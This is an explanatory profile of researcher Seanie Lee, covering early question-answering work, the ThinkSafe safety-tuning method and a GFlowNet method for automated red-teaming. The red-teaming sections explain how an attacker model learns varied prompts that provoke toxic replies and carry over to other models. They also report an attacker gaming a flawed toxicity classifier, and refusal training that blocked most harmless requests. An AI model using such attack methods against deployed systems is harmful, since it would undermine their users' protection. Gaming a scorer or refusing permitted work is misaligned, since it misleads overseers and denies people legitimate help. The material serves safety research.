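# Seanie Lee's research at KAIST and Mila on language model safety

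## Who is Seanie Lee, and where did Lee train?

Seanie Lee is a machine learning researcher who trained at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and works on the safety of large language models. A language model is a program that estimates which word, or fragment of a word, comes next in a text. After training on a large body of writing, it can answer questions or write code by producing one fragment after another. Lee's first papers dealt with narrower language problems, such as making question-answering systems work on unfamiliar kinds of text. Since 2024, most of Lee's first-author papers have been about how to find requests that provoke harmful output and how to prevent that output with little computation.

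### Doctoral training

Lee's doctoral school is KAIST's graduate school of AI, now named after Kim Jaechul. English spellings of the name vary; KAIST's Machine Learning and Intelligence Lab, also in the school, uses "Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI". Lee's GitHub profile has the description "Ph.D. student at KAIST" and lists the research group as MLAI, which KAIST professor Sung Ju Hwang leads. Lee also links there to a blog on mathematics and statistics, and calls mathematics a hobby.

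The profile doesn't list a supervisor, but Lee's publications point clearly to Hwang. Lee's entry in dblp, a public computer science bibliography, lists ten conference and workshop papers up to 2025 with Lee as first author. Hwang co-authored eight of them and is listed last on six, the position usually given to the head of the group in machine learning papers.

Juho Lee, who co-wrote seven of those eight papers, may have co-supervised Seanie Lee, but this is unconfirmed. A long collaboration between two research groups would also explain the shared authorship.

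### Career up to 2023

Lee's public profiles list no earlier degrees and no start date for the doctorate, so this timeline is a rough one based on publications. Lee's first publication listed in dblp is a 2018 journal article with Reinald Kim Amplayo and Min Song on sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text. In October 2019, Lee, Donggyu Kim and Jangwon Park released a workshop paper, *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training* (2019). In April 2020, Lee and Kyubyong Park released a tool that converts Chinese characters into their Mandarin pronunciation.

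Lee's first paper with Hwang, from May 2020, is about generating questions and answers from a passage of text. Lee was working with Hwang's group by then, perhaps as a doctoral student or perhaps on an earlier degree. Juho Lee first appears as a co-author a year later. The earliest firm evidence that Seanie Lee was a doctoral student is from March 2023, when KAIST announced that Lee had won an Apple fellowship as a doctoral student there.

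The fellowship, Apple Scholars in AIML, supports doctoral students in computer science and engineering. Apple (2023) named 22 recipients that year and placed Lee under "Data-Centric AI", research that improves a system by improving its training data. Two other recipients, at the University of California, San Diego and at Tsinghua University, were in the same category. Each scholar receives funding, internship opportunities and an Apple researcher as a mentor.

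The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily's *KAIST PhD Student Shin Lee Selected as Apple Machine Learning Research Scholar* (2023) uses the name "Shin Lee" in the headline and "Lee Shin-ui" in the text. Both names refer to Seanie Lee, who is the only KAIST student on Apple's 2023 list. According to the newspaper, Lee was the first scholar from Korea in the programme, which began in 2020 and provides two years of support.

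The newspaper also credited Lee with 11 papers at leading AI conferences. That figure matches dblp if one counts two papers from the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) but not the 2019 workshop paper. Lee was first author of five of the 11. The newspaper gave Lee's field as transfer learning, which means retraining a large model for a new purpose after it has been trained on a large amount of images or text.

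Lee told the newspaper of plans to apply AI to natural sciences such as physics, in support of other scientific fields, and did not mention safety when discussing the future. Lee published in that direction soon afterwards, as second author of an October 2023 paper on drug discovery, though the work was in chemistry rather than physics.

### Internships and present post

Lee's GitHub profile also lists a past internship at Apple in Cambridge but gives no date. *Effective and Efficient Conversation Retrieval for Dialogue State Tracking*, released in February 2024, probably came out of that internship. Its four other authors, Jianpeng Cheng, Joris Driesen, Alexandru Coca and Anders Johannsen, appear nowhere else in Lee's publication list, and neither Hwang nor Juho Lee is a co-author.

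During an internship at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, Lee worked on a method for finding harmful prompts, which Lee and ten co-authors released in May 2024. The method used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that learns to sample objects with probability proportional to their reward. Lee's GitHub profile seems to date from about this period, since it lists large language models and GFlowNets as current interests.

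Lee did a third internship at Krafton, a South Korean game company. Lee did the research for *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, January 2026) there, according to the paper, though its byline gives Lee's affiliation as KAIST. Lee's list of papers on Google Scholar also includes *It Takes Two* (May 2026), a paper on privacy from KAIST and a company called DeepAuto.ai.

No published profile gives a completion date for Lee's doctorate or lists a later position. Lee's latest listed affiliation is KAIST, in a January 2026 byline, but Lee could have been either a student or a graduate who had stayed on.

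### The ideas behind the work

Lee's papers use a small set of training methods, most of which are older than the concern with safety. The most basic is fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a large, general collection of text and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model learns the new behaviour and keeps most of its general ability. Transfer learning, Lee's field in 2023, is often done this way.

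Fine-tuning in this sense requires example answers to copy, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to score answers. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For comparison, *It Takes Two* includes a method by Lan and colleagues that uses a simple reward. An assistant has access to some personal facts that it needs for a task and others that it should not reveal. The reward is the share of needed facts that the answer includes minus the share of private facts that it reveals. An answer with three of four needed facts and one of two private facts scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

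The example also shows a weakness of rewards. An assistant that reveals everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that reveals nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0, so opposite failures get the same score. *It Takes Two* makes a similar objection, that a single score for a whole answer mixes up success at the task with respect for privacy.

Data augmentation means adding altered or generated examples to a training set. If a question-answering system has too few examples, a developer can reword the existing questions or have another model write new ones. How much this helps depends on whether the added examples are correct and different enough from the old ones for the system to learn something new.

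In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the judgements of a large "teacher" model. The student takes less computing power to run, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes, so the quality of the teacher's output matters. In the 2024 dialogue paper, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote short summaries of conversations, which became the training labels for a smaller model. Three human judges examined 135 of the summaries and found 90.3% consistent with the instructions given to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

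Red-teaming is the search for prompts that make a model respond harmfully, so that developers can fix the faults. People can write these prompts by hand or train a second language model to write them. Safety tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning it on pairs of harmful requests and good refusals.

A safety guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts and responses as harmful or harmless without changing the main model. An operator can use its output to block an exchange. Running the guard alongside the main model requires extra computation for every exchange it checks, which is why Lee later worked on smaller guards.

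### How the pieces fit together in one paper

*ThinkSafe* applies nearly all of these methods to a single problem in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning has made these models much better at mathematics and programming, but it can also weaken their earlier safety tuning. Restoring the refusals can then damage the models' reasoning, a loss that Huang and colleagues call a "safety tax".

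Earlier remedies mostly relied on distillation: a larger teacher wrote safe answers, and the reasoning model trained on them. Lee and colleagues suspected that the trouble lay in making the student imitate a different model's way of writing. They proposed to let the student write its own safety lessons, in the following steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the reasoning model.
2. Give the copy a set of harmful prompts, each with an added instruction that says the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. Give it a set of harmless prompts with no added instruction.
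3. Pass all the answers through a safety guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and discard those that it classifies as unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the original model on what remains.

The method assumes that a model which complies with a harmful request often still has the knowledge to recognise the harm, and that a plain instruction is enough to bring it out. Since the copy writes all its answers before fine-tuning begins, the method avoids the repeated sampling that makes reinforcement learning slow.

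A short piece of mathematics supports the choice of self-written data. Let p be the original model's probability distribution over answers to a given prompt, and let α be the probability that one of its answers passes the guard. Let p⁺ be the same distribution restricted to passing answers and rescaled to sum to one. Now take any distribution r that contains only passing answers, such as the filtered output of a teacher. Its distance from the original model, in the sense of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, splits into two parts:

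KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first part is the same for every r, and equals log 2, or about 0.69, if half of the model's answers pass. The second part is zero only when r is p⁺. The model's own passing answers therefore require the smallest change of all the training targets that satisfy the guard.

This holds exactly for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the added instruction changes which refusals the model tends to write, so the training target is no longer quite p⁺. On these prompts, the method stays closer to the original than a teacher would, but only if the instruction causes less distortion than the mismatch with the teacher. Lee and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for the average over both types of prompt. They also acknowledge that a small KL divergence does not by itself determine how well the model reasons afterwards, so reasoning has to be tested experimentally.

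The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, with about 0.6 billion parameters. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse without any reasoning, and SafeChain relies on a larger teacher model. HarmBench and StrongReject are collections of harmful requests, while the XSTest column covers harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. The reasoning score is the average of four mathematics and science tests.

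| Method | Harmful responses, HarmBench (%) | Harmful responses, StrongReject (%) | Wrong refusals, XSTest (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.44 | 66.45 | 5.20 | 44.95 |
| DirectRefusal | 43.85 | 11.82 | 83.60 | 40.62 |
| SafeChain | 58.64 | 72.84 | 0.00 | 39.86 |
| ThinkSafe | 40.37 | 33.87 | 6.40 | 43.97 |

DirectRefusal scored very well on StrongReject, but the trained model refused more than four in five harmless requests. ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by about one point and kept wrong refusals near their original level. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by about five points and increased harmful responses on StrongReject. Teacher size does not fully explain such losses, because Lee and colleagues also saw reasoning decline when the training data came from a different model of similar size, which fits their account of the mismatch.

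On the same small model, ThinkSafe also achieved better safety than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning and in about one-seventh of the time. But a model that responds harmfully to 40% of the HarmBench requests is still far from safe. The larger Qwen3-1.7B did better, responding harmfully to 28.74% of the requests after the training, down from 52.66% before.

The method also depends heavily on the guard that filters its training data. If the guard passes a harmful answer, the model is trained to imitate it, and if the guard is too strict, it removes useful examples.

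## What did Lee work on before safety?

Before 2024, most of Lee's first-author papers dealt with language systems that do badly on unfamiliar text because they were trained on too few hand-labelled examples, or on only one kind. For the 2019 workshop paper, Lee, Kim and Park trained a question-answering system on several datasets at once so that it would learn features common to all of them. The papers that followed were about training systems with less labelled data.

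Many of these experiments use extractive question answering, in which a system receives a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer it. The usual training set is SQuAD, a collection of questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The question-answering scores below are exact match, the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is the same as a human annotator's.

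### Generating questions and answers

In *Generating Diverse and Consistent QA pairs from Contexts*, Seanie Lee and colleagues built a model that generates questions and answers from a passage. Lee was joint first author with Dong Bok Lee, also at KAIST. The paper appeared at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and lists Seanie Lee's affiliations as KAIST and 42Maru, a South Korean company.

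A passage supports many different questions, but a generator that learns to produce the single likeliest output tends to write generic ones. This model, a hierarchical conditional variational autoencoder, gets its variety from latent variables. These are random values that the model draws before it writes anything, and they settle choices that the passage leaves open, such as what to ask about. It produces each pair in four steps:

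1. Draw a question variable, a list of 50 numbers, from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and width depend on the passage.
2. Draw an answer variable, a set of 20 choices with ten options each. The probabilities depend on the passage and the question variable.
3. Use the answer variable to mark an answer in the passage.
4. Use the question variable, the answer and the passage to write a question.

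In the last step the model always picks the most likely next word, so all the variety comes from the random draws. A new draw of the question variable can produce a new question even when the answer stays the same. From a passage on the Scotland Act 1998, for example, the model generated one question about which act passed in 1998 and another about which act governs the role of the Scottish parliament.

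During training, a second network takes a human-written question and answer and proposes latent variables from which the model could rebuild them. The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding. It also penalises the KL divergence between these proposals and the distributions in steps 1 and 2, because the model will have only the passage when it writes new questions. Lee and colleagues cut this penalty to a tenth of its normal weight, since a strong penalty can lead a model to ignore its latent variables.

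Random draws also make it more likely that a question will not fit its answer. The "information-maximizing" part of the model is meant to prevent this by increasing their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, which should be high when the two fit. Mutual information is too hard to compute exactly, so Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell matching question-answer pairs from randomly shuffled ones, and used its success as a lower estimate. The rest of the model trains alongside the classifier to make the matching pairs easy to recognise.

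To test the generated pairs, Lee and colleagues trained BERT-base, a standard language model of the time, on those pairs alone and then tested it on human-written SQuAD questions. It scored 71.18%, against 60.49% when trained on pairs from Semantic-QG, the best earlier generator in the comparison. With pairs from a version of the new generator that had no latent variables, it scored 56.08%. Adding the question variable raised the score to 58.66%, then adding the answer variable raised it to 69.46%, and adding the information term raised it to 71.18%.

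The biggest improvement came when the model started choosing its own answers instead of taking them from an older extraction program, so better choices of what to ask about probably mattered more than varied wording. The information term helped more on two other datasets, Natural Questions (real search-engine queries) and TriviaQA, adding more than five points on each.

Generated question-answer pairs are most useful as a supplement to human-written ones. Adding them to the SQuAD training data raised exact match from 80.25% to 82.37%. The gain was larger on Natural Questions, where a system trained only on SQuAD scored 42.77%, and 48.44% after further training on pairs the model had generated from that dataset's passages. Training on human-written data for Natural Questions gave 61.65%, so the generated pairs closed only about 30% of the gap. On TriviaQA they closed about 8%. Lee and colleagues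 attributed the shortfall to differences between the other datasets and SQuAD, on which the generator had been trained.

### Contrasting right and wrong sentences

Text generators usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word from the correct words before it. In use, the model has to continue from its own words, which may include errors of a kind it never saw in training. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and it can lead to poor text on unfamiliar inputs.

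In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation* (ICLR 2021), Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020) tried to reduce exposure bias by showing the model wrong sentences as well as right ones. In contrastive learning, a network turns the source text and each possible output into separate lists of numbers. Training makes the source's list more similar to the correct output's list and less similar to the wrong outputs' lists.

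The simplest way to get wrong outputs is to use the correct outputs for other inputs in the same training batch. But a translation of an unrelated sentence is so plainly wrong that a pre-trained model learns little from it. Lee and colleagues made harder examples by altering the model's internal representation of the correct sentence.

To make a hard negative, which they called an "imposter", they moved the representation slightly in the direction that most quickly made the correct sentence less probable. The result is still close to the original but has lost its meaning. To make a hard positive, or "distant-target", they moved the representation away from the source, then adjusted it to bring the model's word predictions back towards the original ones. They turned some of these representations back into words. For a question about an American footballer's tackles, the distant-target only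 replaced "make" with "record", while the imposter was ungrammatical.

The contrastive loss puts a number on how well the model separates right from wrong. Let s be the similarity between the source and the correct sentence, and let w₁ and w₂ be its similarities to two wrong sentences. The paper's formula, written as a loss to minimise, is:

loss = −log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(w₁/τ) + e^(w₂/τ)) ]

The temperature τ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, magnifies small differences in similarity. If the correct sentence has a similarity of 0.8, an imposter 0.7 and an unrelated sentence 0.1, the exponentials are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁷ ≈ 1,097 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the loss is −log(2,981 / 1,099) ≈ −1.00. The imposter accounts for 99.8% of the denominator, so training pushes almost entirely against the imposter.

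Many versions of this loss also include the correct sentence in the denominator, which keeps the loss above zero. With the same similarities, the loss would then be 0.31. Replacing the imposter with a second unrelated sentence would lower it to 0.002, leaving the model almost nothing to learn.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on T5-small, a pre-trained text generator. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with contrastive learning that uses only random wrong sentences. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with a human-written text, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the strongest system in the paper's own comparison.

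| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Random wrong sentences | Full method | Strongest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English translation, BLEU | 32.43 | 32.03 | 33.96 | 38.5 |
| Summarisation, ROUGE-L | 29.16 | 29.41 | 30.59 | 39.25 |
| Question generation, BLEU-4 | 18.54 | 18.45 | 19.19 | 26.95 |

The full method beat ordinary training on all three tasks, by between 0.65 and 1.53 points, while training with random wrong sentences slightly lowered two of the three scores. Twenty human judges compared the outputs without knowing which model had written them, and 70% preferred the new method's summaries and 85% preferred its questions. But the strongest systems still performed much better, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the method would also improve larger models.

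It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reducing exposure bias, because the experiments measured the quality of finished text rather than how well the model recovers from its own mistakes. In translation, most of the benefit came from distant-targets, the extra correct examples, which added 1.07 points alone. Imposters, the wrong examples, added only 0.12 points alone.

### Adding learned noise to words

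Lee's next paper was again about question answering and data augmentation. Common ways of augmenting text, such as deleting words or swapping in synonyms, are risky for this task because changing a single word can change the answer. In *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021) kept the words the same and altered their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. "Out-of-distribution" means that the test questions come from a different kind of text than the training questions. The paper appeared at ACL 2021. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) later cited it as earlier work on augmentation in *HarmAug*, a paper on safety guard models.

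The method multiplies each number in an embedding by a random value close to one. If the number is 0.50 and the random value is 1.2, the model receives 0.60. A small network uses each word's context to set the average and spread of its random values, so some words can change more than others.

This network is trained with two opposing objectives. The question-answering model must still find the right answer after the change, which discourages noise that destroys meaning. A KL penalty keeps the noise close to a fixed bell curve centred on one. That curve has some width, so the network can't meet both objectives by adding no noise. The question-answering model trains on the original and altered versions of every example, weighted equally.

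Lee and colleagues trained the system only on SQuAD and tested it on five other sets of questions. The table gives exact-match scores for BERT-base. SSMBA is an earlier augmentation method that hides some words and has a language model fill them in. "Fixed noise" draws every random value from the same bell curve without learning anything.

| Test questions | No augmentation | SSMBA | Fixed noise | Learned noise |
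|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (same source as training) | 81.32 | 78.17 | 81.77 | 82.24 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 76.42 | 74.33 | 77.95 | 78.60 |
| New York Times | 77.54 | 74.31 | 77.92 | 78.11 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 45.34 | 39.96 | 46.40 | 47.27 |
| Reddit posts | 63.94 | 59.29 | 65.50 | 65.93 |
| Amazon reviews | 60.74 | 56.57 | 61.57 | 62.42 |

Learned noise scored best on every row, even when compared with four other methods that the table leaves out. SSMBA made BERT worse everywhere, probably because it replaced some words that were needed to answer the questions. Averaged over the five unseen sets, learned noise added about 1.7 points to the score without augmentation, and fixed noise added about 1.1. Roughly two-thirds of the benefit therefore came from using this kind of noise, and the rest came from learning how much to apply to each word.

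Results were less consistent with T5-small, which writes its answers instead of marking them in the passage. Learned noise raised its score by 2.2 points on the biomedical questions but lowered it by 0.4 on Reddit posts. All the models still did much worse on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. Even with learned noise, BERT answered 82% of SQuAD questions correctly but only 47% of the biomedical ones.

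Lee and colleagues also compared the method with the question generator from 2020. BERT trained with learned noise on SQuAD alone outperformed BERT trained with 240,422 additional generated pairs, and combining the two did better still. Learned noise also requires no separate generator and adds fewer than two million parameters to BERT's 110 million. However, the comparison used SQuAD test questions, so it doesn't show which method is better on unfamiliar text, where the generated pairs had helped most in 2020.

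The network learned to apply more noise to rare words than to common ones, and in one example it applied the least noise to the words that looked like an answer. Lee and colleagues could not explain why particular words received more noise than others, or how much the differences affected training.

### Transfer learning in 2022 and 2023

By the time of the Apple fellowship in 2023, Lee's work had expanded beyond language. dblp lists first-author papers from 2022 on training across several languages and on meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. *Self-Distillation for Further Pre-training of Transformers* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2022) covers both images and text. Lee did that work during an internship at the National University of Singapore, and it appeared at ICLR 2023.

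The paper concerns further pre-training, a step that developers sometimes add between general training and fine-tuning. In this step, the model learns to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled examples from the new task. This often helps language models, but Lee and colleagues found that an image model, the Vision Transformer, could overfit, meaning it learned the peculiarities of those examples and then did worse on new images.

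Their remedy is a form of knowledge distillation in which the teacher and student are the same size and start from the same model. The developer first pre-trains one copy of the original model further to make the teacher. A fresh copy, the student, then gets the same further pre-training, with an added penalty when its internal representations differ from the teacher's. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the labelled examples. *ThinkSafe* later used a similar method to have a model learn from a copy of itself.

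Lee and colleagues compared self-distillation with plain fine-tuning, ordinary further pre-training and three techniques that limit how much a model changes during fine-tuning. Self-distillation had the highest average score on all six image datasets and all four text datasets. On a dataset of bird photographs, its accuracy was 58.06%, against 55.55% for fine-tuning and 55.72% for further pre-training. Doubling the length of further pre-training lowered accuracy to 53.41%, so extra training time does not explain the gain. The benefit was greatest when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals, self-distillation beat fine-tuning by 13 percentage points.

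Some of the other margins were small. On one text dataset, about chemicals and proteins, self-distillation scored 82.87 and the best rival 82.73, a difference within the variation between runs. The method also requires a second round of pre-training, and further rounds improved the results little. Lee and colleagues proved that self-distillation tightens an upper bound on the error after fine-tuning, but only for a simplified model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Experiments with real transformers supported the theory, as the fine-tuned weights stayed closer to their starting values and the gap between training and test error shrank.

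## What did Lee and the Mila researchers build to find diverse attacks?

Lee and a group of researchers at Mila built an attacker model, a language model trained to write red-teaming prompts that probe a target model for many different weaknesses. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented the method and appeared at ICLR 2025. Variety matters because safety tuning on one kind of attack may leave the target open to others.

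### The collaboration

The paper's byline gives KAIST as Lee's only affiliation, and a footnote mentions the Mila internship without dates. Lee's GitHub profile doesn't list the internship, so we know only that it began before the paper came out.

Six of Lee's ten co-authors had a Mila affiliation: Minsu Kim, Lynn Cherif, David Dobre, Gauthier Gidel, Yoshua Bengio and Moksh Jain. Another senior co-author, Esmeralda S. Whitammer (Nikolay Malkin in older records), was a postdoctoral researcher at Mila until May 2024, then moved to the University of Edinburgh.

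Members of this group had already developed the main parts of the method. Jain, Bengio and their co-authors introduced the GFlowNet in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). They had in mind uses such as drug discovery, where tests are expensive and a varied batch of promising molecules is more useful than many near-copies of one. Whitammer was first author on *Trajectory balance* (2022), which contains the training loss that Lee later used.

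Jain, Bengio and Whitammer also worked on *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), which showed how to fine-tune a language model as a GFlowNet. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at classifying sentences as subjective or objective with ten labelled examples. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at ICLR 2024, as Whitammer notes in *Papers and presentations*.

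### Why reward maximisation causes mode collapse

Earlier automated red-teaming often used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, with a classifier's toxicity score for the target's response as the reward. The average reward is highest when the attacker always writes its single best prompt.

Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 4, 3 and 1. An attacker that writes only the first earns an average of 4. Using either of the other two lowers the average, so the attacker learns to stop writing them, even though the second is nearly as good as the first. This failure, in which a generator produces only a few near-identical outputs, is called mode collapse.

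A GFlowNet samples in proportion to reward instead. The rewards add up to 8, so the probabilities should be 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The average reward drops to 3.25, but the attacker now finds all three weaknesses.

Developers had tried to keep prompts varied within reinforcement learning. A common method is a KL penalty, which keeps the attacker close to the original language model, and Hong and colleagues added a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. In theory, the penalty alone should be enough, because the ideal solution under it is also a spread of prompts. But Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Active Attacks* that PPO, the algorithm Hong and colleagues used, learns only from what the current attacker writes, so it cannot easily return to older prompts to avoid forgetting them. GFlowNet training can reuse old prompts stored in a replay buffer.

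### The trajectory balance loss

The trajectory balance loss measures how far the attacker is from the right probability for a given prompt x:

loss = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Here p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing the whole prompt x, R(x) is the prompt's reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when p(x) equals R(x)/Z.

In the example, Z is 8. If the attacker gives the first prompt a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the loss on that prompt is (log(8 × 0.9 / 4))², or about 0.35. If the other two prompts each get 0.05, the loss on the second is (log(8 × 0.05 / 3))², or about 4.06. Neglecting a good prompt therefore produces a much larger loss than overusing the best one. However, training computes the loss only on sampled prompts, so it doesn't penalize the attacker for leaving out a kind of attack entirely.

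There are too many possible prompts to add up all their rewards, so the training process learns an estimate of Z along with the attacker. Older GFlowNet losses compared probabilities one step at a time, so an unexpected reward at the end of a sequence could take many updates to affect the choice of its first words. *Trajectory balance* compares probabilities over the whole sequence at once. This made training faster, but relying on long samples can make individual updates noisier.

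### Rewarding toxicity and naturalness

Lee and colleagues defined a prompt's reward as toxicity times naturalness:

R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) × N(x)^(1/γ)

T(x) is the toxicity score, the geometric mean of the classifier's scores for five responses from the target. N(x), the naturalness term, is the probability that a reference copy of the attacker, saved before GFlowNet training, assigns to the prompt. It discourages gibberish, which simple filters can catch.

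The constants β and γ control how strongly each part counts. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 and β to 0.1. This value of β raises the toxicity score to the tenth power, so a score of 0.9 contributes a factor of about 0.35, and a score of 0.5 contributes only about 0.001.

The two parts of the reward, toxicity and probability under the reference model, were hard to balance. In one comparison, three grammatical prompts had nearly the same toxicity, but their log-probabilities were about −83, −88 and −26. The third prompt therefore received a far higher reward without being more harmful. It was also the shortest, and each additional word tends to make a prompt less probable. Giving more weight to toxicity would have encouraged strange text that the classifier wrongly rates as toxic.

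### Training in two stages

Lee and colleagues dealt with this by using the GFlowNet mainly to collect prompts, then training a fresh attacker on the collection. The attacker was GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on 3,003 toxic prompts from existing datasets, and save a copy.
2. Train the model as a GFlowNet for 5,000 updates. Mix newly written prompts with old ones from the replay buffer, and vary the randomness of the new ones.
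3. Keep the new prompts that have a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100.
4. Return to the saved copy and train it to make the kept prompts as probable as possible.

Step 4 is maximum-likelihood training, the ordinary way of teaching a language model from examples. It gives every kept prompt equal weight, so a prompt that scored 0.71 counts as much as one that scored 0.99. This makes the results depend less on the exact shape of the reward. When Lee and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 1, the GFlowNet alone lost either diversity or toxicity, while the full method kept a good balance between the two.

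The GFlowNet stage was still necessary. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, it collected 9,021 prompts that passed the filter. When Lee and colleagues used PPO with the novelty bonus instead, they collected none, so there were no prompts to train on in step 4.

### Results on 2024 models

Lee and colleagues tested attacks on five models, all now old: GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The GFlowNet alone worked well on the first two, which had little protection, but its toxicity rate fell sharply on the three safety-tuned models. The researchers suspected that toxic responses from those models were too rare to guide the GFlowNet's training.

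The table shows the results for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, including when Lee and colleagues tried the attackers' prompts on ten other models. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm with no reward for diversity.

| Method | Toxicity rate on Gemma-2b-it (%) | Toxicity rates on ten other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.45 | 0 on nine, 90.81 on one |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0.00 | 0 on all ten |
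| GFlowNet alone | 11.57 | 4.48 to 43.64 |
| Full method | 85.16 | 22.94 to 77.16 |

REINFORCE had the highest toxicity rate on Gemma-2b-it, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one other model, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2, where it worked more often than the full method's prompts (66.63%). The full method's prompts worked at least some of the time on all ten models. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat and tried its prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where 65% succeeded.

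The method was also faster than the alternatives. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet stage took 1 day, 17 hours and 37 minutes, and the maximum-likelihood stage added 1 hour and 58 minutes. PPO with the novelty bonus took more than four days, and REINFORCE took more than five. A developer can also reuse the stored prompts for a new target by scoring them again and repeating only the short maximum-likelihood stage. Lee and colleagues did this for five models and got higher toxicity rates than when they reused the old attacker unchanged.

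### Using the attacks for safety tuning

Lee and colleagues next tested whether training on the prompts could make a model safer. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six methods: the four in the table, an attacker fine-tuned only on existing toxic prompts, and GPT-2 prompted with a few examples. They had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to these prompts, then trained a separate copy of it on each method's prompts and refusals. They attacked each of the six copies with prompts from all six methods.

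The version tuned on the full method's prompts responded harmfully to 3.75% of that method's attacks. The other five versions responded harmfully to between 81.09% and 92.27% of them, about the same as before tuning. However, the attacks came from the same attacker that had supplied the successful version's training data.

Lee and colleagues also concluded that this version was the most robust to attacks from other reinforcement learning methods, but the evidence for that is weaker. Prompts from REINFORCE and from PPO with the novelty bonus had a toxicity rate of zero against all six versions, so those results can't be used to rank them. The clearest supporting result comes from the GFlowNet alone, the first stage of the same method. Its attacks succeeded 0.74% of the time against this version and about 11% or 12% against the others.

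Safety tuning barely changed the model's scores on six general benchmarks, which cover abilities such as common-sense reasoning and mathematics. The largest change was a 1.11-point drop on ARC, a set of science questions. None of the six benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Such refusals were a serious side effect of refusal training in the later *ThinkSafe* experiments.

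Another problem is that Llama-Guard, a safety model from Meta, both supplied the reward for attacks on the safety-tuned targets and evaluated the results. If Llama-Guard wrongly scores some kind of response as toxic, the attacker can learn to provoke that response, and the evaluation will count it as a success.

Lee and colleagues had seen an attacker exploit a classifier in this way. When they used an older hate-speech classifier as the reward, the attacker learned to write prompts that Llama-2-7b-chat refused but the classifier still scored as toxic, at 0.90 or more in several cases. Llama-Guard gave the same exchanges scores near zero. Switching to Llama-Guard fixed that error, but a second, independent judge would have been a better test of the final attacker. The robustness results also cover only the six methods compared, not human red-teamers or other automated attacks.

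### Limitations and possible misuse

Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the classifier limits the method, and that whether a response is harmful is often subjective and depends on where a model is used. They also noted the computation needed for training, since the target model must produce several responses to each new prompt.

In their ethics statement, the researchers warn that someone could use the method to attack commercial models on a large scale, because the prompts transfer between models. They released the code publicly and urged caution in deploying language models. One defence they proposed was to filter responses with the classifier used to train the attacker. This should stop many of the attacks, since the attacker learned to provoke responses that this classifier labels as toxic. But it requires running a guard model, and Lee tried to reduce the computing resources this takes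 in *HarmAug*, which also used the red-teaming method as a baseline and a test bed.

### What later researchers changed

Two later papers found that the 2024 method still suffered from mode collapse. The first, *Active Attacks* by Yun and colleagues, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and shares two authors, Kim and Bengio, with Lee's paper. It found that the GFlowNet attacker tended to stick to the easiest kinds of attack. In one set of examples, the attacker kept rewording the same sort of request for private information.

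Lee and colleagues had measured diversity by cosine distance, which compares numerical representations of the prompts. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could score well on this measure while mostly belonging to the same category of harm, so they added a measure that compares the prompts' categories.

To fix this, they changed the target during training. At regular intervals, they safety-tuned it on the attacks found so far, so that they no longer earned a high reward. They then restarted the attacker from its original state and emptied its replay buffer, which pushed it towards weaknesses it had not yet found. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds. The extra tuning added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a run of more than 22 hours.

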